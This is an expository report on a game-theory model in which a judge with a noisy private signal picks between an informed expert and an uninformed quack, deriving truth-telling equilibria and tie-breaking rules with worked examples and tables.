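# Truth-telling equilibria when a judge chooses between an informed and an uninformed speaker

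## The game: two speakers, one expert, and a judge who must pick

In the economics of communication, a truth-telling equilibrium is one in which a speaker who knows a fact reports it exactly, because no other report would serve him better. Such equilibria are rare when speakers care only about winning the listener over. One game with speakers like these has a judge, an expert who knows the fact, and a quack who knows nothing about it. Both speakers make claims the judge cannot check, and each wants her to pick him. She wants to pick the expert but does not know which speaker he is.

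Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, proved that the expert can nonetheless tell the exact truth in equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the judge. Their construction relies on the cases in which the judge finds both speakers equally credible. She can then pick either, and she can do so in a way that makes the quack do equally well with every claim he might make. The expert then does best by saying what he knows. Hörner and Onuchic have in mind human raters who choose between chatbot answers and audiences who choose between news sources, but the model is abstract and would fit rival consultants just as well. The paper first appeared in January 2026. The November 2026 version corrects some of the earlier results and supersedes it.

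### Why costless talk can carry information

Cheap talk, as Farrell (1987) describes it in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, consists of messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and can't be verified by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that a listener can still have reason to believe such messages. Her action in response to them does affect payoffs, so a speaker whose interests overlap enough with hers harms himself by misleading her.

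Their example is a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire a worker, Sally, for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability and the undemanding job suits someone of low ability. Sally knows her ability and Rayco does not. Suppose that an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, which bores her, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. Then she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her, since a lie would get her the job with the lower payoff. Suppose instead that the demanding job is better paid and performance is hard to monitor, so the less able Sally also gets 2 from it, with the other payoffs unchanged. Then she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

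Many situations lie somewhere between the two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it, where the sender prefers a somewhat different action from the receiver. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) uses a simple version in which the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action equal to it, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias *b*. If *b* is 0.1, exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium, because the sender would add 0.1 to the truth, the receiver would subtract it, and the sender would then add more.

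Vague messages can still be credible. If the sender says only "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, the receiver's best response is to act at the middle of the interval, at 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between these two, so he does not care which word he uses. With a larger number he prefers "high". With a smaller one he prefers "low", because exaggerating to "high" would raise the action too far. At this bias no finer division works, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the receiver learns nothing from the sender's message. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this interval form under quite general conditions and that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such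 equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

Two speakers who want only to be picked look much more like the second Sally than like this moderately biased sender. What they want does not depend on the truth, and the judge learns nothing from the claim "I am the expert", because the quack will make it too. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a sender always wants the same one of two decisions, and every equilibrium is uninformative. But that example has a single sender, and a receiver with no information of her own. With two speakers, the expert and the judge both want her to pick him. Only the quack's interests conflict with the judge's, and she needs some way for the expert's knowledge to show.

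### The benchmark model

The fact at issue, called the state, is a number ω that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The expert observes ω, while the quack knows only this distribution. Each speaker knows his own role and therefore the other's, since there is always exactly one expert. The judge considers the two speakers equally likely to be the expert.

The speakers send their messages at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. A message is any number between −1 and 1. Before she chooses, the judge also sees a private signal,

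s = ω + ε,

where the error ε is equally likely to take any value between −ε̄ and ε̄. The noise width ε̄ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Everyone knows ε̄, but only the judge sees s. She must then select one of the two speakers. If she selects the expert, she and the expert get 1 and the quack gets 0. If she selects the quack, he gets 1 and the other two get 0. Nobody's payoff depends directly on what anyone said, which is what makes the talk cheap.

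The judge sees neither the state nor the speakers' roles, but she receives a signal within ε̄ of the state, so a smaller ε̄ makes her better informed. She can tell that any message further than ε̄ from her signal is false. Suppose that ε̄ is 0.5 and the state is 0.8. Her signal then falls between 0.3 and 1.3. If it is 0.6, she can conclude that the state is at least 0.1, so a speaker who said −0.4 cannot have told the truth.

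The judge needs the hint. Without it, the quack could match any strategy of the expert's by sending each message exactly as often as the expert sends it on average. The pair of messages would then look the same whichever speaker was the expert, and the judge would be right half the time, even if the expert always told the truth. The expert's only advantage is that his messages can vary with the state, and the judge can detect this only if she has other information that also varies with the state.

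The forced choice also matters because, if the judge could decline to pick anyone, she could identify the expert every time by asking each speaker whether he is the expert. She would pick the one who says yes if only one does, and nobody if both do. When the expert says yes, the quack would get nothing whether he lied or confessed, so he would have no reason to lie. As Hörner and Onuchic note, this method depends on there being exactly one expert. If each speaker's role were independent of the other's, two claims of expertise would not prove that anyone had lied. Since the judge must pick someone, she cannot punish conflicting claims this way and has to rely on what the speakers say about the state.

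The benchmark's other features mostly keep the algebra short. Hörner and Onuchic also study more general versions of the game that drop several of them, including the uniform distribution of states and the assumption that one speaker is fully informed and the other uninformed.

### Equilibrium, and why a player would randomise

Hörner and Onuchic solve the game for its perfect Bayesian equilibria, the usual solution concept for games that unfold in stages and in which some players know more than others. Such an equilibrium specifies each player's strategy and the beliefs on which the players act. In this game, each speaker sends a message that maximizes his chance of being picked, given how the other two players behave, and the judge picks the speaker she thinks is more likely to be the expert. She forms her beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the speakers' strategies whenever those strategies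 can produce the messages and signal she sees. For combinations that should never arise, the concept does not restrict her beliefs.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a set of strategies can meet the technical conditions for an equilibrium and still be an implausible forecast of what people will do.

A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The quack has to mix against a truthful expert, spreading his messages out. If he always said 0.3, for example, the judge would recognise him by that number, since the state almost never equals 0.3 exactly, and he would never win.

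A player will mix, however, only among options that give him the same expected payoff. If one message gave the quack a 30 percent chance of selection and another gave him 20 percent, he would drop the second. The University of Trier's *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* states the theorem on mixed equilibria, which also requires that the options a player leaves unused give him no higher expected payoff than the ones he uses. For a quack who is to use every number between −1 and 1, these requirements reduce to the indifference condition, under which every message must give him the same chance of selection, as he calculates it without knowing the state.

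The same logic applies to the judge. She must pick the speaker she thinks is more likely to be the expert, and she can choose at random only when she finds the two equally likely. In that case, she can pick them with unequal probabilities, since her payoff is the same whatever the probabilities are. An equilibrium can therefore have her use the probabilities that keep the quack indifferent, though it is fair to ask why a real judge would choose them.

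### Babbling, and reports of the sign only

In some of the game's many equilibria, the speakers tell little or no truth. In a babbling equilibrium, both speakers draw their messages at random from the same distribution, regardless of the state, and the judge picks by tossing a fair coin. Neither speaker can gain by speaking differently because she ignores what they say, and she has no reason to listen to random messages. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, as Farrell and Rabin stress. This includes the case of the first Sally, where they consider babbling absurd for people who share a language. When the speakers babble in the present game, the judge picks the expert half the time. Her signal does not help her, because neither message is related to the state.

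Hörner and Onuchic also describe a partly informative equilibrium. The expert reports only whether the state is positive or negative, "+" or "−", and the quack says one or the other at random. If the speakers disagree, the judge picks the one whose sign matches the sign of her signal. If they agree, she tosses a coin. Nobody gains by deviating. When the state is positive, her signal is more likely to be positive than negative, so the expert does best to say "+". The quack doesn't know which sign is right, and by symmetry both serve him equally well.

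The judge's chance of success takes a line of arithmetic. Half the time the quack happens to say the same as the expert, and she is right with probability 1/2. The other half of the time she is right if her signal has the same sign as the state. It can have the wrong sign only when the state is closer to zero than ε̄, and averaged over all states the chance of this is ε̄/4. Altogether she picks the expert with probability

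½ · ½ + ½ · (1 − ε̄/4) = ¾ − ε̄/8.

Even a judge whose hint is nearly perfect therefore fails about a quarter of the time. She may know the state almost exactly, but speakers who say only "+" or "−" give her very little to check against it. The table compares her chances in these two equilibria with her chances when the expert reports the exact state, for which Hörner and Onuchic give a formula.

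| Noise width ε̄ | Babbling | Sign only | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 73.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| 0.9 | 50.0% | 63.8% | 68.5% |

Exact reports help the judge most when she already knows a good deal. They improve her performance by 21 percentage points over hearing only signs when the noise width is 0.1, but by fewer than five when it is 0.9.

### The main theorem

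Of the game's many equilibria, Hörner and Onuchic look for the one that gives the judge the best chance, before play begins, of selecting the expert. Their first theorem shows that in this equilibrium the expert always reports the exact state. The quack picks a number at random, with all values between −1 and 1 equally likely, so his messages have the same distribution as the expert's. The judge rejects a speaker whose message her signal rules out. When it rules out neither message, she breaks the tie in a way that rewards messages far from 0. More than one selection rule supports this equilibrium, and the theorem does not specify which one she uses.

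In this equilibrium, the judge leans towards extreme claims without giving the speakers a reason to exaggerate. An extreme message is less likely in advance to agree with her signal, and the extra weight she gives it when it does agree only makes up for that disadvantage.

Hörner and Onuchic first assume that the expert tells the truth. This leaves a game between the judge and the quack, the truth-telling game, which is zero-sum because the quack wins exactly when the judge picks wrongly. They construct selection rules under which the quack, facing a truthful expert, does equally well with every message. Next they let the expert say anything, and show that he does best to report the state when he faces such a judge and a quack who spreads his messages evenly. Finally, they show that no equilibrium gives the judge a better chance of picking the expert. She could not improve that chance by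 committing to a selection rule in advance or by making the speakers talk one after the other.

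## Checking each message against what the judge already knows

Suppose that the expert always reports the true state, as Hörner and Onuchic assume at the start of their proof. The judge's signal s is never further than ε̄ from the state, so it is never further than ε̄ from what the expert says. She can use this to test both speakers. A message m is consistent with her signal if

|m − s| ≤ ε̄,

which means that m could be the true state, given what she has seen. The expert's message always passes this test. The quack's passes only if his guess happens to fall close enough to her signal.

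Hörner and Onuchic interpret the signal as a few elementary facts that the judge knows about a subject. If she knows that Roman numerals had no zero, she can expose a supposed historian of Rome whose account depends on one. This fact doesn't help her choose between two accounts when neither mentions a zero.

### One consistent message, or two

Because the expert always passes this check, either one message or both are consistent with what the judge already knows. If only one is, its sender must be the expert, so she picks him and learns the state.

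In the second, both messages are consistent, and she compares how likely her evidence is under each assignment of roles. Let f_E(m) be the density of the expert's messages at m, averaged over all states, and f_Q(m) the density of the quack's. (A density measures how often values near a given point occur.) Let P(s | m) be the density of her signal when the state is m. Since the error is uniform, P(s | m) equals 1/(2ε̄) if m is within ε̄ of s, and 0 otherwise.

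If speaker 1 is the expert, the state is m₁, and speaker 2 has merely guessed m₂. If speaker 2 is the expert, it is the other way round. The likelihoods of seeing m₁, m₂ and s are therefore

speaker 1 is the expert: f_E(m₁) · f_Q(m₂) · P(s | m₁)

speaker 2 is the expert: f_Q(m₁) · f_E(m₂) · P(s | m₂).

States are spread evenly over an interval of length 2, so a truthful expert's messages have density ½ everywhere. If the quack copies the distribution of states, his messages have density ½ too. When both messages are consistent, each product is ½ · ½ · 1/(2ε̄) = 1/(8ε̄). The judge therefore still considers the two speakers equally likely to be the expert, and either choice is optimal.

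Among the messages she can't rule out, the judge doesn't favor those closer to her signal, because the noise is uniform. With a signal of 0.6 and ε̄ = 0.5, she finds a speaker who says 0.59 no more credible than one who says 0.12, since an error of 0.01 is just as likely as an error of 0.48. If small errors were more likely than large ones, the closer message would deserve more weight, and if errors had no upper limit, she could never rule a message out for certain.

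Passing the test also doesn't help a speaker if his rival passes too. A consistent message is by itself some evidence of expertise, because the expert always sends one and the quack only sometimes does. But when both speakers pass, the evidence for one exactly offsets the evidence for the other.

### A three-state illustration

A smaller example, made for this report, reduces these calculations to counting. The state is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and the speakers can name only these three numbers. The judge's signal is the state plus or minus ½, with equal probability, so it can take four values, and ε̄ is ½.

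| Judge's signal | Probability | Consistent messages |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1/6 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | −1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 and 1 |
| 1.5 | 1/6 | 1 |

Suppose the expert tells the truth and the quack says each number a third of the time. Speaker 1 says 0, speaker 2 says 1, and the signal is 0.5, so both messages are consistent with the signal. If speaker 1 is the expert, the state was 0 (probability 1/3), the quack guessed 1 (1/3), and the signal fell above the state (1/2). The product is 1/18. If speaker 2 is the expert, the state was 1, the quack guessed 0, and the signal fell below the state, which also gives 1/18. If the signal had been 1.5, the judge could have ruled out the 0 and picked speaker 2 with certainty.

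The example differs from the benchmark only in that the quack names the true state by luck a third of the time. When he does, the judge hears the same number twice and knows the state, but she still doesn't know who the expert is. In the benchmark, the range of states is continuous, so such a coincidence has probability zero.

### Why the quack copies the distribution of states

The two likelihoods are equal only because the quack sends each message as often as the expert does on average. When both messages are consistent, the signal terms cancel, and the judge should pick the speaker with the higher ratio f_E(m)/f_Q(m). If the quack sent a message less often than the expert does, that message would be evidence that its sender is the expert.

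Suppose that in the three-state example the quack says 0 half the time, and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each, because 0 is consistent with both of the likelier signals. If the judge hears 0 and 1 and sees a signal of 0.5, the likelihood of those messages and that signal is 1/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/12 if the speaker who said 1 is the expert, and 1/3 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/24 if the speaker who said 0 is. She picks the speaker who said 1 and is right two times out of three.

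The quack then does badly with his favourite message. Suppose the judge tosses a coin when both speakers say the same thing. He wins one time in six by saying 0 but one time in three by saying 1, so he has a reason to go back to saying 1 more often. Overall, she selects him 25 percent of the time. If he instead says each number equally often, his message is consistent five times out of nine, and she selects him half of those times. He then wins with probability 5/18, or 27.8 percent.

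Hörner and Onuchic derive a general formula for the error of a judge who makes the best use of her evidence. For any pair of messages, the error depends on how many signals are consistent with both, and on the smaller of the two frequencies with which the quack sends them, relative to the expert. The smaller one matters because the judge picks the speaker more likely to be the expert and errs only when the less likely one is. If the quack rarely sends a message relative to the expert, the judge therefore errs less often in every pair that includes it, and the quack can't offset this in those pairs by sending the other message more often.

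The quack can lose a lot by leaving out extreme messages. If ε̄ = 0.5 and he draws his message uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5, the state lies outside this range half the time, and the judge then recognises the expert from his message alone. By the formula, she picks the quack 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent if he spreads his messages over the whole interval. When the state is uniformly distributed, he uses every message, but if extreme states are rare enough, he does better to leave out the most extreme ones.

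### A judge with no signal

Without the signal, the last factor drops out of each likelihood. If the quack copies the expert's overall distribution, the two likelihoods are equal for every pair of messages, and the judge has a 50 percent chance of picking the expert whatever she does.

Taken alone, the expert's messages are no different from the quack's. In the three-state example, both speakers say −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The difference appears only when the judge compares each message with the signal she received. The expert's message is consistent with her signal every time, and the quack's is five times out of nine. The expert's advantage is that his messages are correlated with her signal.

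For their general model, Hörner and Onuchic bound the value of this advantage. They measure how much the distributions of the judge's signal overlap, on average, for two states drawn at random. This measure, β, is 1 if the signal has the same distribution in every state, and it would be 0 if different states never produced the same signal. When the expert is truthful and the other two play optimally, the quack's chance of selection lies between β/2 and ½. A useless signal has β = 1, so both bounds equal ½. In the benchmark, β is ε̄ − ε̄²/3, and the quack's chance is exactly the lower bound. For ε̄ = 0.5, this is the 20.8 percent above. They prove that β is always positive under their assumptions, so the judge can never reduce the quack's chance to zero.

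### Agreement between speakers and consistency of beliefs

Consistency here is between a single message and the judge's own signal, whereas other models use agreement between two speakers. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study a decision-maker who compares the reports of two experts. If both experts have observed the result of the same experiment, a mismatch proves that someone lied, but not who. If their information is uncorrelated, the comparison is uninformative. In the judge's game, the two messages almost always differ even when the expert is honest, because the quack is guessing. The judge therefore learns only by checking each message against her signal, and when a message fails the check, she knows which speaker sent it.

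With more than two senders, the receiver can check each message against what the majority report, which she can't do when there are only two speakers and they contradict each other. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, consider three or more senders who all know the state. They call the receiver's beliefs "unilaterally consistent" if she accepts any report that all senders but one have in common.

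Game theorists also apply the word "consistent" to beliefs. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a solution concept that specifies what each player believes about how the game has gone so far. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that, for situations that can arise in equilibrium, consistent beliefs are those formed by Bayes' rule, as the judge's already are. Consistency in this sense is a requirement on her reasoning, whatever the messages are.

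The two notions differ in the babbling equilibrium. There the expert's messages are unrelated to the state, so either speaker's message may lie further than ε̄ from the judge's signal. A judge who follows Bayes' rule still thinks each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, because an inconsistent message exposes the quack only if the expert can be relied on to tell the truth.

### Which messages are most likely to pass

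The quack does not know the state, but he can work out how likely each message is to be consistent. Suppose that he says m and the state is ω. The judge's signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between ω − ε̄ and ω + ε̄, and his message passes if the signal is also within ε̄ of m. The probability of this is 1 − |m − ω|/(2ε̄), or zero if m and ω are more than 2ε̄ apart. Averaged over all states, his chance of passing is

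P(m is consistent) = ε̄ − [(m + 2ε̄ − 1)₊² + (−m + 2ε̄ − 1)₊²] / (8ε̄),

where x₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The leading ε̄ would be his chance if every point within 2ε̄ of his message were a possible state. When his message is near an end of the interval, part of that range lies above 1 or below −1, where the state can never be. The first squared term subtracts the resulting loss at the upper end, and the second subtracts the loss at the lower end.

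| Noise width ε̄ | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| 1 (upper limit) | 75.0% | 68.8% | 50.0% |

For any ε̄, a message at either end of the interval passes with probability ε̄/2. When the judge is well informed, all messages in a broad middle range are equally likely to pass. At ε̄ = 0.25, this range runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Once ε̄ reaches 0.5, the quack's message is most likely to pass if it is 0, and the chance falls as it moves away from 0. The three-state example has the same pattern, since 0 is consistent with probability 2/3, and −1 and 1 are each consistent with probability 1/2.

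These differences matter because the quack can win only when his message is consistent. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both messages were consistent, the quack's chance of selection would be half the figure in the table. At ε̄ = 1, he would win 37.5 percent of the time by saying 0 and 25 percent by saying 1, so he would not be willing to spread his messages evenly.

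## How the judge's tie-breaking makes the quack indifferent

If the judge settled ties with a coin toss, the quack would prefer one message over the others. In the three-state example, where 0 passes the judge's check more often than −1 or 1, he would win 1/3 of the time by saying 0 and 1/4 of the time by saying −1 or 1, so he would always say 0.

The judge would then have no reason to keep tossing coins, because she would know that anyone who says −1 or 1 is the expert. So a truthful expert, a quack who spreads his messages evenly and a judge who tosses coins can't form an equilibrium.

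The benchmark has the same problem. With a noise width of 0.1, a quack who faces a judge who breaks ties by tossing a coin wins 5 percent of the time with any message between −0.8 and 0.8, but only 2.5 percent of the time with a message at either end, so he would keep to the middle. Hörner and Onuchic point out that with coin tosses their model reproduces the pandering that prevails in models where a speaker's payoff is his reputation.

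The judge doesn't have to break ties by tossing a coin, however. How she breaks them is part of her strategy, so the equilibrium has to determine it. Simon and Zame (1990) treated ties in a similar way in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*. They considered games whose payoffs jump at points where the underlying problem doesn't determine who gets what. They made the rule that settles such cases part of the solution rather than part of the game's description, and proved that such a solution always exists.

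### Solving the three-state example

Suppose the judge favours the more extreme speaker. When the two messages differ but are both consistent with her signal, she picks the speaker whose message is further from 0 with probability *a*. When the speakers say the same thing, she still tosses a coin. Her signal is never consistent with both −1 and 1, so when different messages tie, one of them is always 0.

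If the quack says 0, the state is also 0 a third of the time. Both speakers have then said 0, and he wins half of these cases. Two thirds of the time, the state is −1 or 1. His message is then consistent half the time, and since he is the more moderate speaker, he wins with probability 1 − *a*. Altogether, his chance is

saying 0: 1/3 · 1/2 + 2/3 · 1/2 · (1 − a) = 1/6 + (1 − a)/3.

If he says 1, he again has a one-in-three chance of matching the expert and winning the coin toss half the time. When the state is 0, his message is consistent half the time, and he now wins with probability *a*. When the state is −1, his message always fails the check. His chance is

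saying 1: 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/2 · a = 1/6 + a/6.

By symmetry, the quack is as likely to win by sending −1 as by sending 1. Indifference therefore requires (1 − a)/3 = a/6, which gives a = 2/3. The quack then wins with probability 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18 whatever the message.

The quack is indifferent only if *a* is exactly 2/3. He would say only 0 if *a* were lower, and never say 0 if it were higher. For example, if the judge always chose the more extreme speaker, the quack would get 1/3 for saying 1 and only 1/6 for saying 0, so he would exaggerate every time.

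A quack who spreads his messages evenly wins 5/18 of the time whatever *a* is, including when the judge breaks ties by tossing a coin. When the judge favours the extreme speaker, the quack's chance of winning rises for some messages and falls for others, but the average stays the same.

### What the quack wins, whatever the rule

In the benchmark, if the expert is truthful and the quack spreads his messages evenly, the quack's average payoff doesn't depend on how the judge breaks ties. She wrongly picks him in half of all ties and never picks him otherwise. His chance of selection, averaged over his messages, is therefore half the probability that his message is consistent.

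His chance of passing with a given message m was ε̄ minus two squared terms, one for each end of the interval, divided by 8ε̄. The area under each squared term, as m runs from −1 to 1, is (2ε̄)³/3. Adding the two areas, halving the sum because the interval has length 2, and dividing by 8ε̄ gives an average correction of ε̄²/3. The quack's payoff is therefore

Π = ½ · (ε̄ − ε̄²/3).

This is also the judge's error rate. At a noise width of 1, it comes to 1/3.

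Under the indifference condition, every message gives the quack the same payoff. Since the average payoff across messages is Π, each message must yield exactly Π. The judge must then find tie-breaking probabilities that give every message this payoff.

### How often each message must win its ties

The quack's chance of winning with m is his chance of passing the check multiplied by his chance of winning once he has passed. Hörner and Onuchic write the second factor as ζ(m). Since the product must equal Π,

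ζ(m) = Π / P(m is consistent).

For example, when ε̄ = 1, the message 0 is consistent three quarters of the time and must win 4/9 of its ties, because 3/4 · 4/9 = 1/3. The message 1 is consistent only half the time, so it must win 2/3 of its ties.

| Noise width ε̄ | Quack's payoff Π | Share of ties that 0 must win | Share of ties that 1 must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
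| 0.25 | 11.5% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 66.7% |

The better informed the judge is, the more strongly she must favour a speaker at the very end of the interval. At a noise width of 0.1, she must pick him in about 29 of every 30 ties. The quack still wins exactly half of his ties overall, because he ties more often with the moderate messages, with which he wins less than half of his ties.

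The condition can hold only if the judge can reward extreme messages enough without having to pick anyone with a probability above 1. A message at the end of the interval passes the consistency check with probability ε̄/2, so it must win a share of its ties equal to 2Π/ε̄, or 1 − ε̄/3. This is below 1 for every noise width, so she can always make the quack willing to say 1 or −1. This is possible because extreme states are as common as any others. If they were rare enough, even winning every tie would not make up for the risk of failing the check.

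The judge has more than enough freedom to satisfy the condition for all messages at once. The condition imposes one equation for each possible message, while her rule can depend on both messages and on her signal. If two different rules each leave the quack indifferent, then infinitely many do, because every fixed mixture of the two also leaves him indifferent. His chance of being chosen under a mixture is the corresponding weighted average of his chances under the two rules.

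The judge doesn't always have to randomise. In the benchmark, two messages that can tie do so over a whole range of equally likely signals. The quack doesn't see her signal, so his chances are the same whether she picks the more extreme speaker with probability 0.6 each time, or picks that speaker for every signal in 60 percent of the range and the other speaker for the rest.

Still, ζ is an average over all the messages a rival might send, so it doesn't determine how the judge should choose when one speaker has said 0.3 and the other 0.5. For that she needs a rule that covers every pair of messages.

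### A rule that looks only at the more extreme message

The main example in Hörner and Onuchic is the "max rule". When both messages are consistent, the judge picks the more extreme speaker with a probability φ that depends only on how far that speaker's message is from 0.

To find φ, take a quack who says some m near the top of the interval, and let m′ be the true state, which is also the expert's message. As before, m is consistent with probability 1 − |m − m′|/(2ε̄). The quack's payoff has to satisfy

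2Π = φ(m) · ∫ [1 − (m − m′)/(2ε̄)] dm′ + ∫ [1 − (m′ − m)/(2ε̄)] · [1 − φ(m′)] dm′,

where the first integral runs from m − 2ε̄ to m and the second from m to 1. The factor 2 on the left comes from the density of the state, which is ½.

The first integral covers the states below m, where the quack is the more extreme speaker. The judge breaks ties in his favor with probability φ(m), which is the same for all these states and so stands outside the integral. The second integral covers the states above m, where the expert is the more extreme speaker. The judge then picks the expert with probability φ(m′) and the quack with probability 1 − φ(m′).

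For m = 1, the second integral is zero because no state lies above 1. The first is the area of a triangle with base 2ε̄ and height 1, which is ε̄. So φ(1) = 2Π/ε̄ = 1 − ε̄/3. A speaker who says 1 is the more extreme one in every tie, so this should equal the share of ties that the message 1 must win, and it does.

Below 1, the equation involves φ at m and at all the points above it. Let t = (1 − m)/(2ε̄) be the distance from the top, measured in units of 2ε̄, and let ψ = 1 − φ be the probability that the more moderate speaker wins. Differentiating the equation twice removes the integrals and leaves

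ψ″ = 2ψ′ − 2ψ,

with ψ = ε̄/3 and ψ′ = 2ε̄/3 at t = 0. The solution is the formula that Hörner and Onuchic give:

φ(m) = 1 − (ε̄/3) · eᵗ · (sin t + cos t).

It holds for messages within 2ε̄ of 1 and at least ε̄ from 0. With a noise width of 0.1, it gives 96.7 percent at m = 1, 92.5 percent at 0.9 and 87.5 percent at 0.8.

Further down, a message can no longer tie with every message above it, because those more than 2ε̄ away are never consistent at the same time. The indifference equation then takes a simple form:

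φ(m) = (weighted average of φ between m and m + 2ε̄) − ε̄/3.

The weights are largest just above m and fall to 0 at m + 2ε̄. Since φ is known near the top, the equation determines it in the stretch of length 2ε̄ just below, then in the stretch below that, and so on. In each stretch, the equation reduces to a linear differential equation with exactly one solution that joins the solution on the stretch above.

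The judge favours the more extreme speaker all the way down to 0, not only near the ends, where messages are less likely to pass her check. With a noise width of 0.1, all messages between −0.8 and 0.8 pass equally often, 10 percent of the time. But a quack who says 0.75 can tie with rivals as high as 0.95, whom the judge favours over him. If she then tossed a coin between 0.75 and everything below it, he would earn less than Π, so she has to offset his losses by giving him better than even odds against the more moderate messages. A quack who says 0.6 then faces the same problem with rivals at 0.75, and needs favourable odds against the messages below him. The same reasoning applies to each lower message until 0.

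The averaging equation shows roughly how fast the advantage shrinks. With those weights, the average distance from m to the messages above it is 2ε̄/3. If φ is close to a straight line, it must fall by ε̄/3 over a distance of 2ε̄/3, so its slope is ½. The line with this slope that reaches 1 at the top is (1 + m)/2. Hörner and Onuchic plot this line as the limit of the max rule when the judge's noise becomes very small, though they have not proved that the rule converges to it.

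Near the centre, the equation has further terms because a message can tie with a more extreme one on the other side of 0. At a noise width of 0.1, for example, 0.05 can tie with −0.1. Hörner and Onuchic work through these cases and prove that exactly one max rule leaves the quack indifferent, and that φ rises steadily from ½ at 0 to 1 − ε̄/3 at 1. It starts at ½ because, if the more extreme message is 0, the other must also be 0.

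The rule favours the more extreme speaker more strongly when the judge is better informed. If the more extreme message is 0.5, she picks its sender 55.6 percent of the time at a noise width of 1, 62.7 percent at 0.5 and 68.7 percent at 0.25. An extreme claim is riskier to make in front of a judge who knows more, so she must reward it more when it passes. Hörner and Onuchic found this pattern in all the curves they computed, but they have no general proof of it.

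Hörner and Onuchic note that the standard existence theorems don't cover the truth-telling game between judge and quack, but constructing the max rule explicitly also shows that an equilibrium exists.

### A rule that looks only at the more moderate message

Hörner and Onuchic also construct a "min rule", under which the judge looks only at the message closer to 0 and picks its sender with a probability that depends on that message's distance from 0. The calculation starts at 0 and works outwards, whereas for the max rule it starts at the most extreme message and works inwards.

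A quack who says 0 is the more moderate speaker in every tie, so his chance of winning a tie must equal the figure in the table above, such as 41.7 percent at a noise width of 0.5. For noise widths ε̄ up to 0.5, this chance is ½ − ε̄/6.

A quack who makes a statement slightly further from 0 meets some rivals who are closer to 0, and he beats those rivals more than half the time. To keep his total at Π, the judge must pick him less often in ties where he is the more moderate speaker. This probability has to be lower the further he is from 0, because more of his rivals are then closer to 0 than he is. Hörner and Onuchic prove that it falls steadily between 0 and 1, and that again only one such rule leaves the quack indifferent.

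The falling probability is the more moderate speaker's chance of being chosen, so it does not penalise extreme claims. If both speakers make rather extreme claims, the judge favours the more extreme one even more strongly than she would if one of them had said 0.

### Three rules compared when the judge's noise is widest

Both rules have an awkward feature. Under the max rule at ε̄ = 1, a judge who hears 0.99 and 1 picks the second speaker two times out of three, though the claims are nearly identical. Hörner and Onuchic looked for rules under which the odds become even as the two messages come together. They could not find a general formula, but they give one for ε̄ = 1. Let m₂ be the more extreme message and m₁ the more moderate one. The judge picks the speaker who said m₂ with probability

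½ + (m₂² − m₁²) / (4(2 − |m₂|)).

The judge's tie-breaking leaves the quack indifferent, which we can check by comparing his chance of being picked with his chance under a coin toss. Suppose he says m ≥ 0. At ε̄ = 1, his message is consistent with probability ¾ − m²/4, so a judge who tossed a coin would pick him with probability 3/8 − m²/8.

He gains on this when the expert is more moderate. Take the states x and −x together, with x less than m. The quack's chances of being consistent in these two states are 1 − (m − x)/2 and 1 − (m + x)/2, which add up to 2 − m. This cancels the same factor in the denominator of the rule, and the gain comes to

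⅛ · ∫ (m² − x²) dx from 0 to m = m³/12.

He loses when the expert is more extreme. For x greater than m, his chances of being consistent at x and −x add up to 2 − x, which again cancels the denominator. The loss is

⅛ · ∫ (x² − m²) dx from m to 1 = 1/24 − m²/8 + m³/12.

Adding the gain to the coin-toss figure and subtracting the loss gives

3/8 − m²/8 + m³/12 − 1/24 + m²/8 − m³/12 = 3/8 − 1/24 = 1/3.

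Every term that contains m has dropped out, so every message wins with probability 1/3, the value of Π at this noise width.

The other two rules also have short formulas at ε̄ = 1. Under the max rule, the more extreme speaker wins with probability ½ + x/(6(2 − x)), where x is the distance of his message from 0. Under the min rule, the more moderate speaker wins with probability 2(6 − 6x + x²)/(3(3 − x)²), where x is now the distance of the more moderate message from 0. This probability falls from 4/9 at x = 0 to 1/6 at x = 1. The table gives the probability that the judge picks the more extreme speaker under each rule.

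| Distances of the two messages from 0 | Max rule | Min rule | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 54.2% |
| 0 and 1 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 66.7% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 and 1 | 66.7% | 78.7% | 54.8% |

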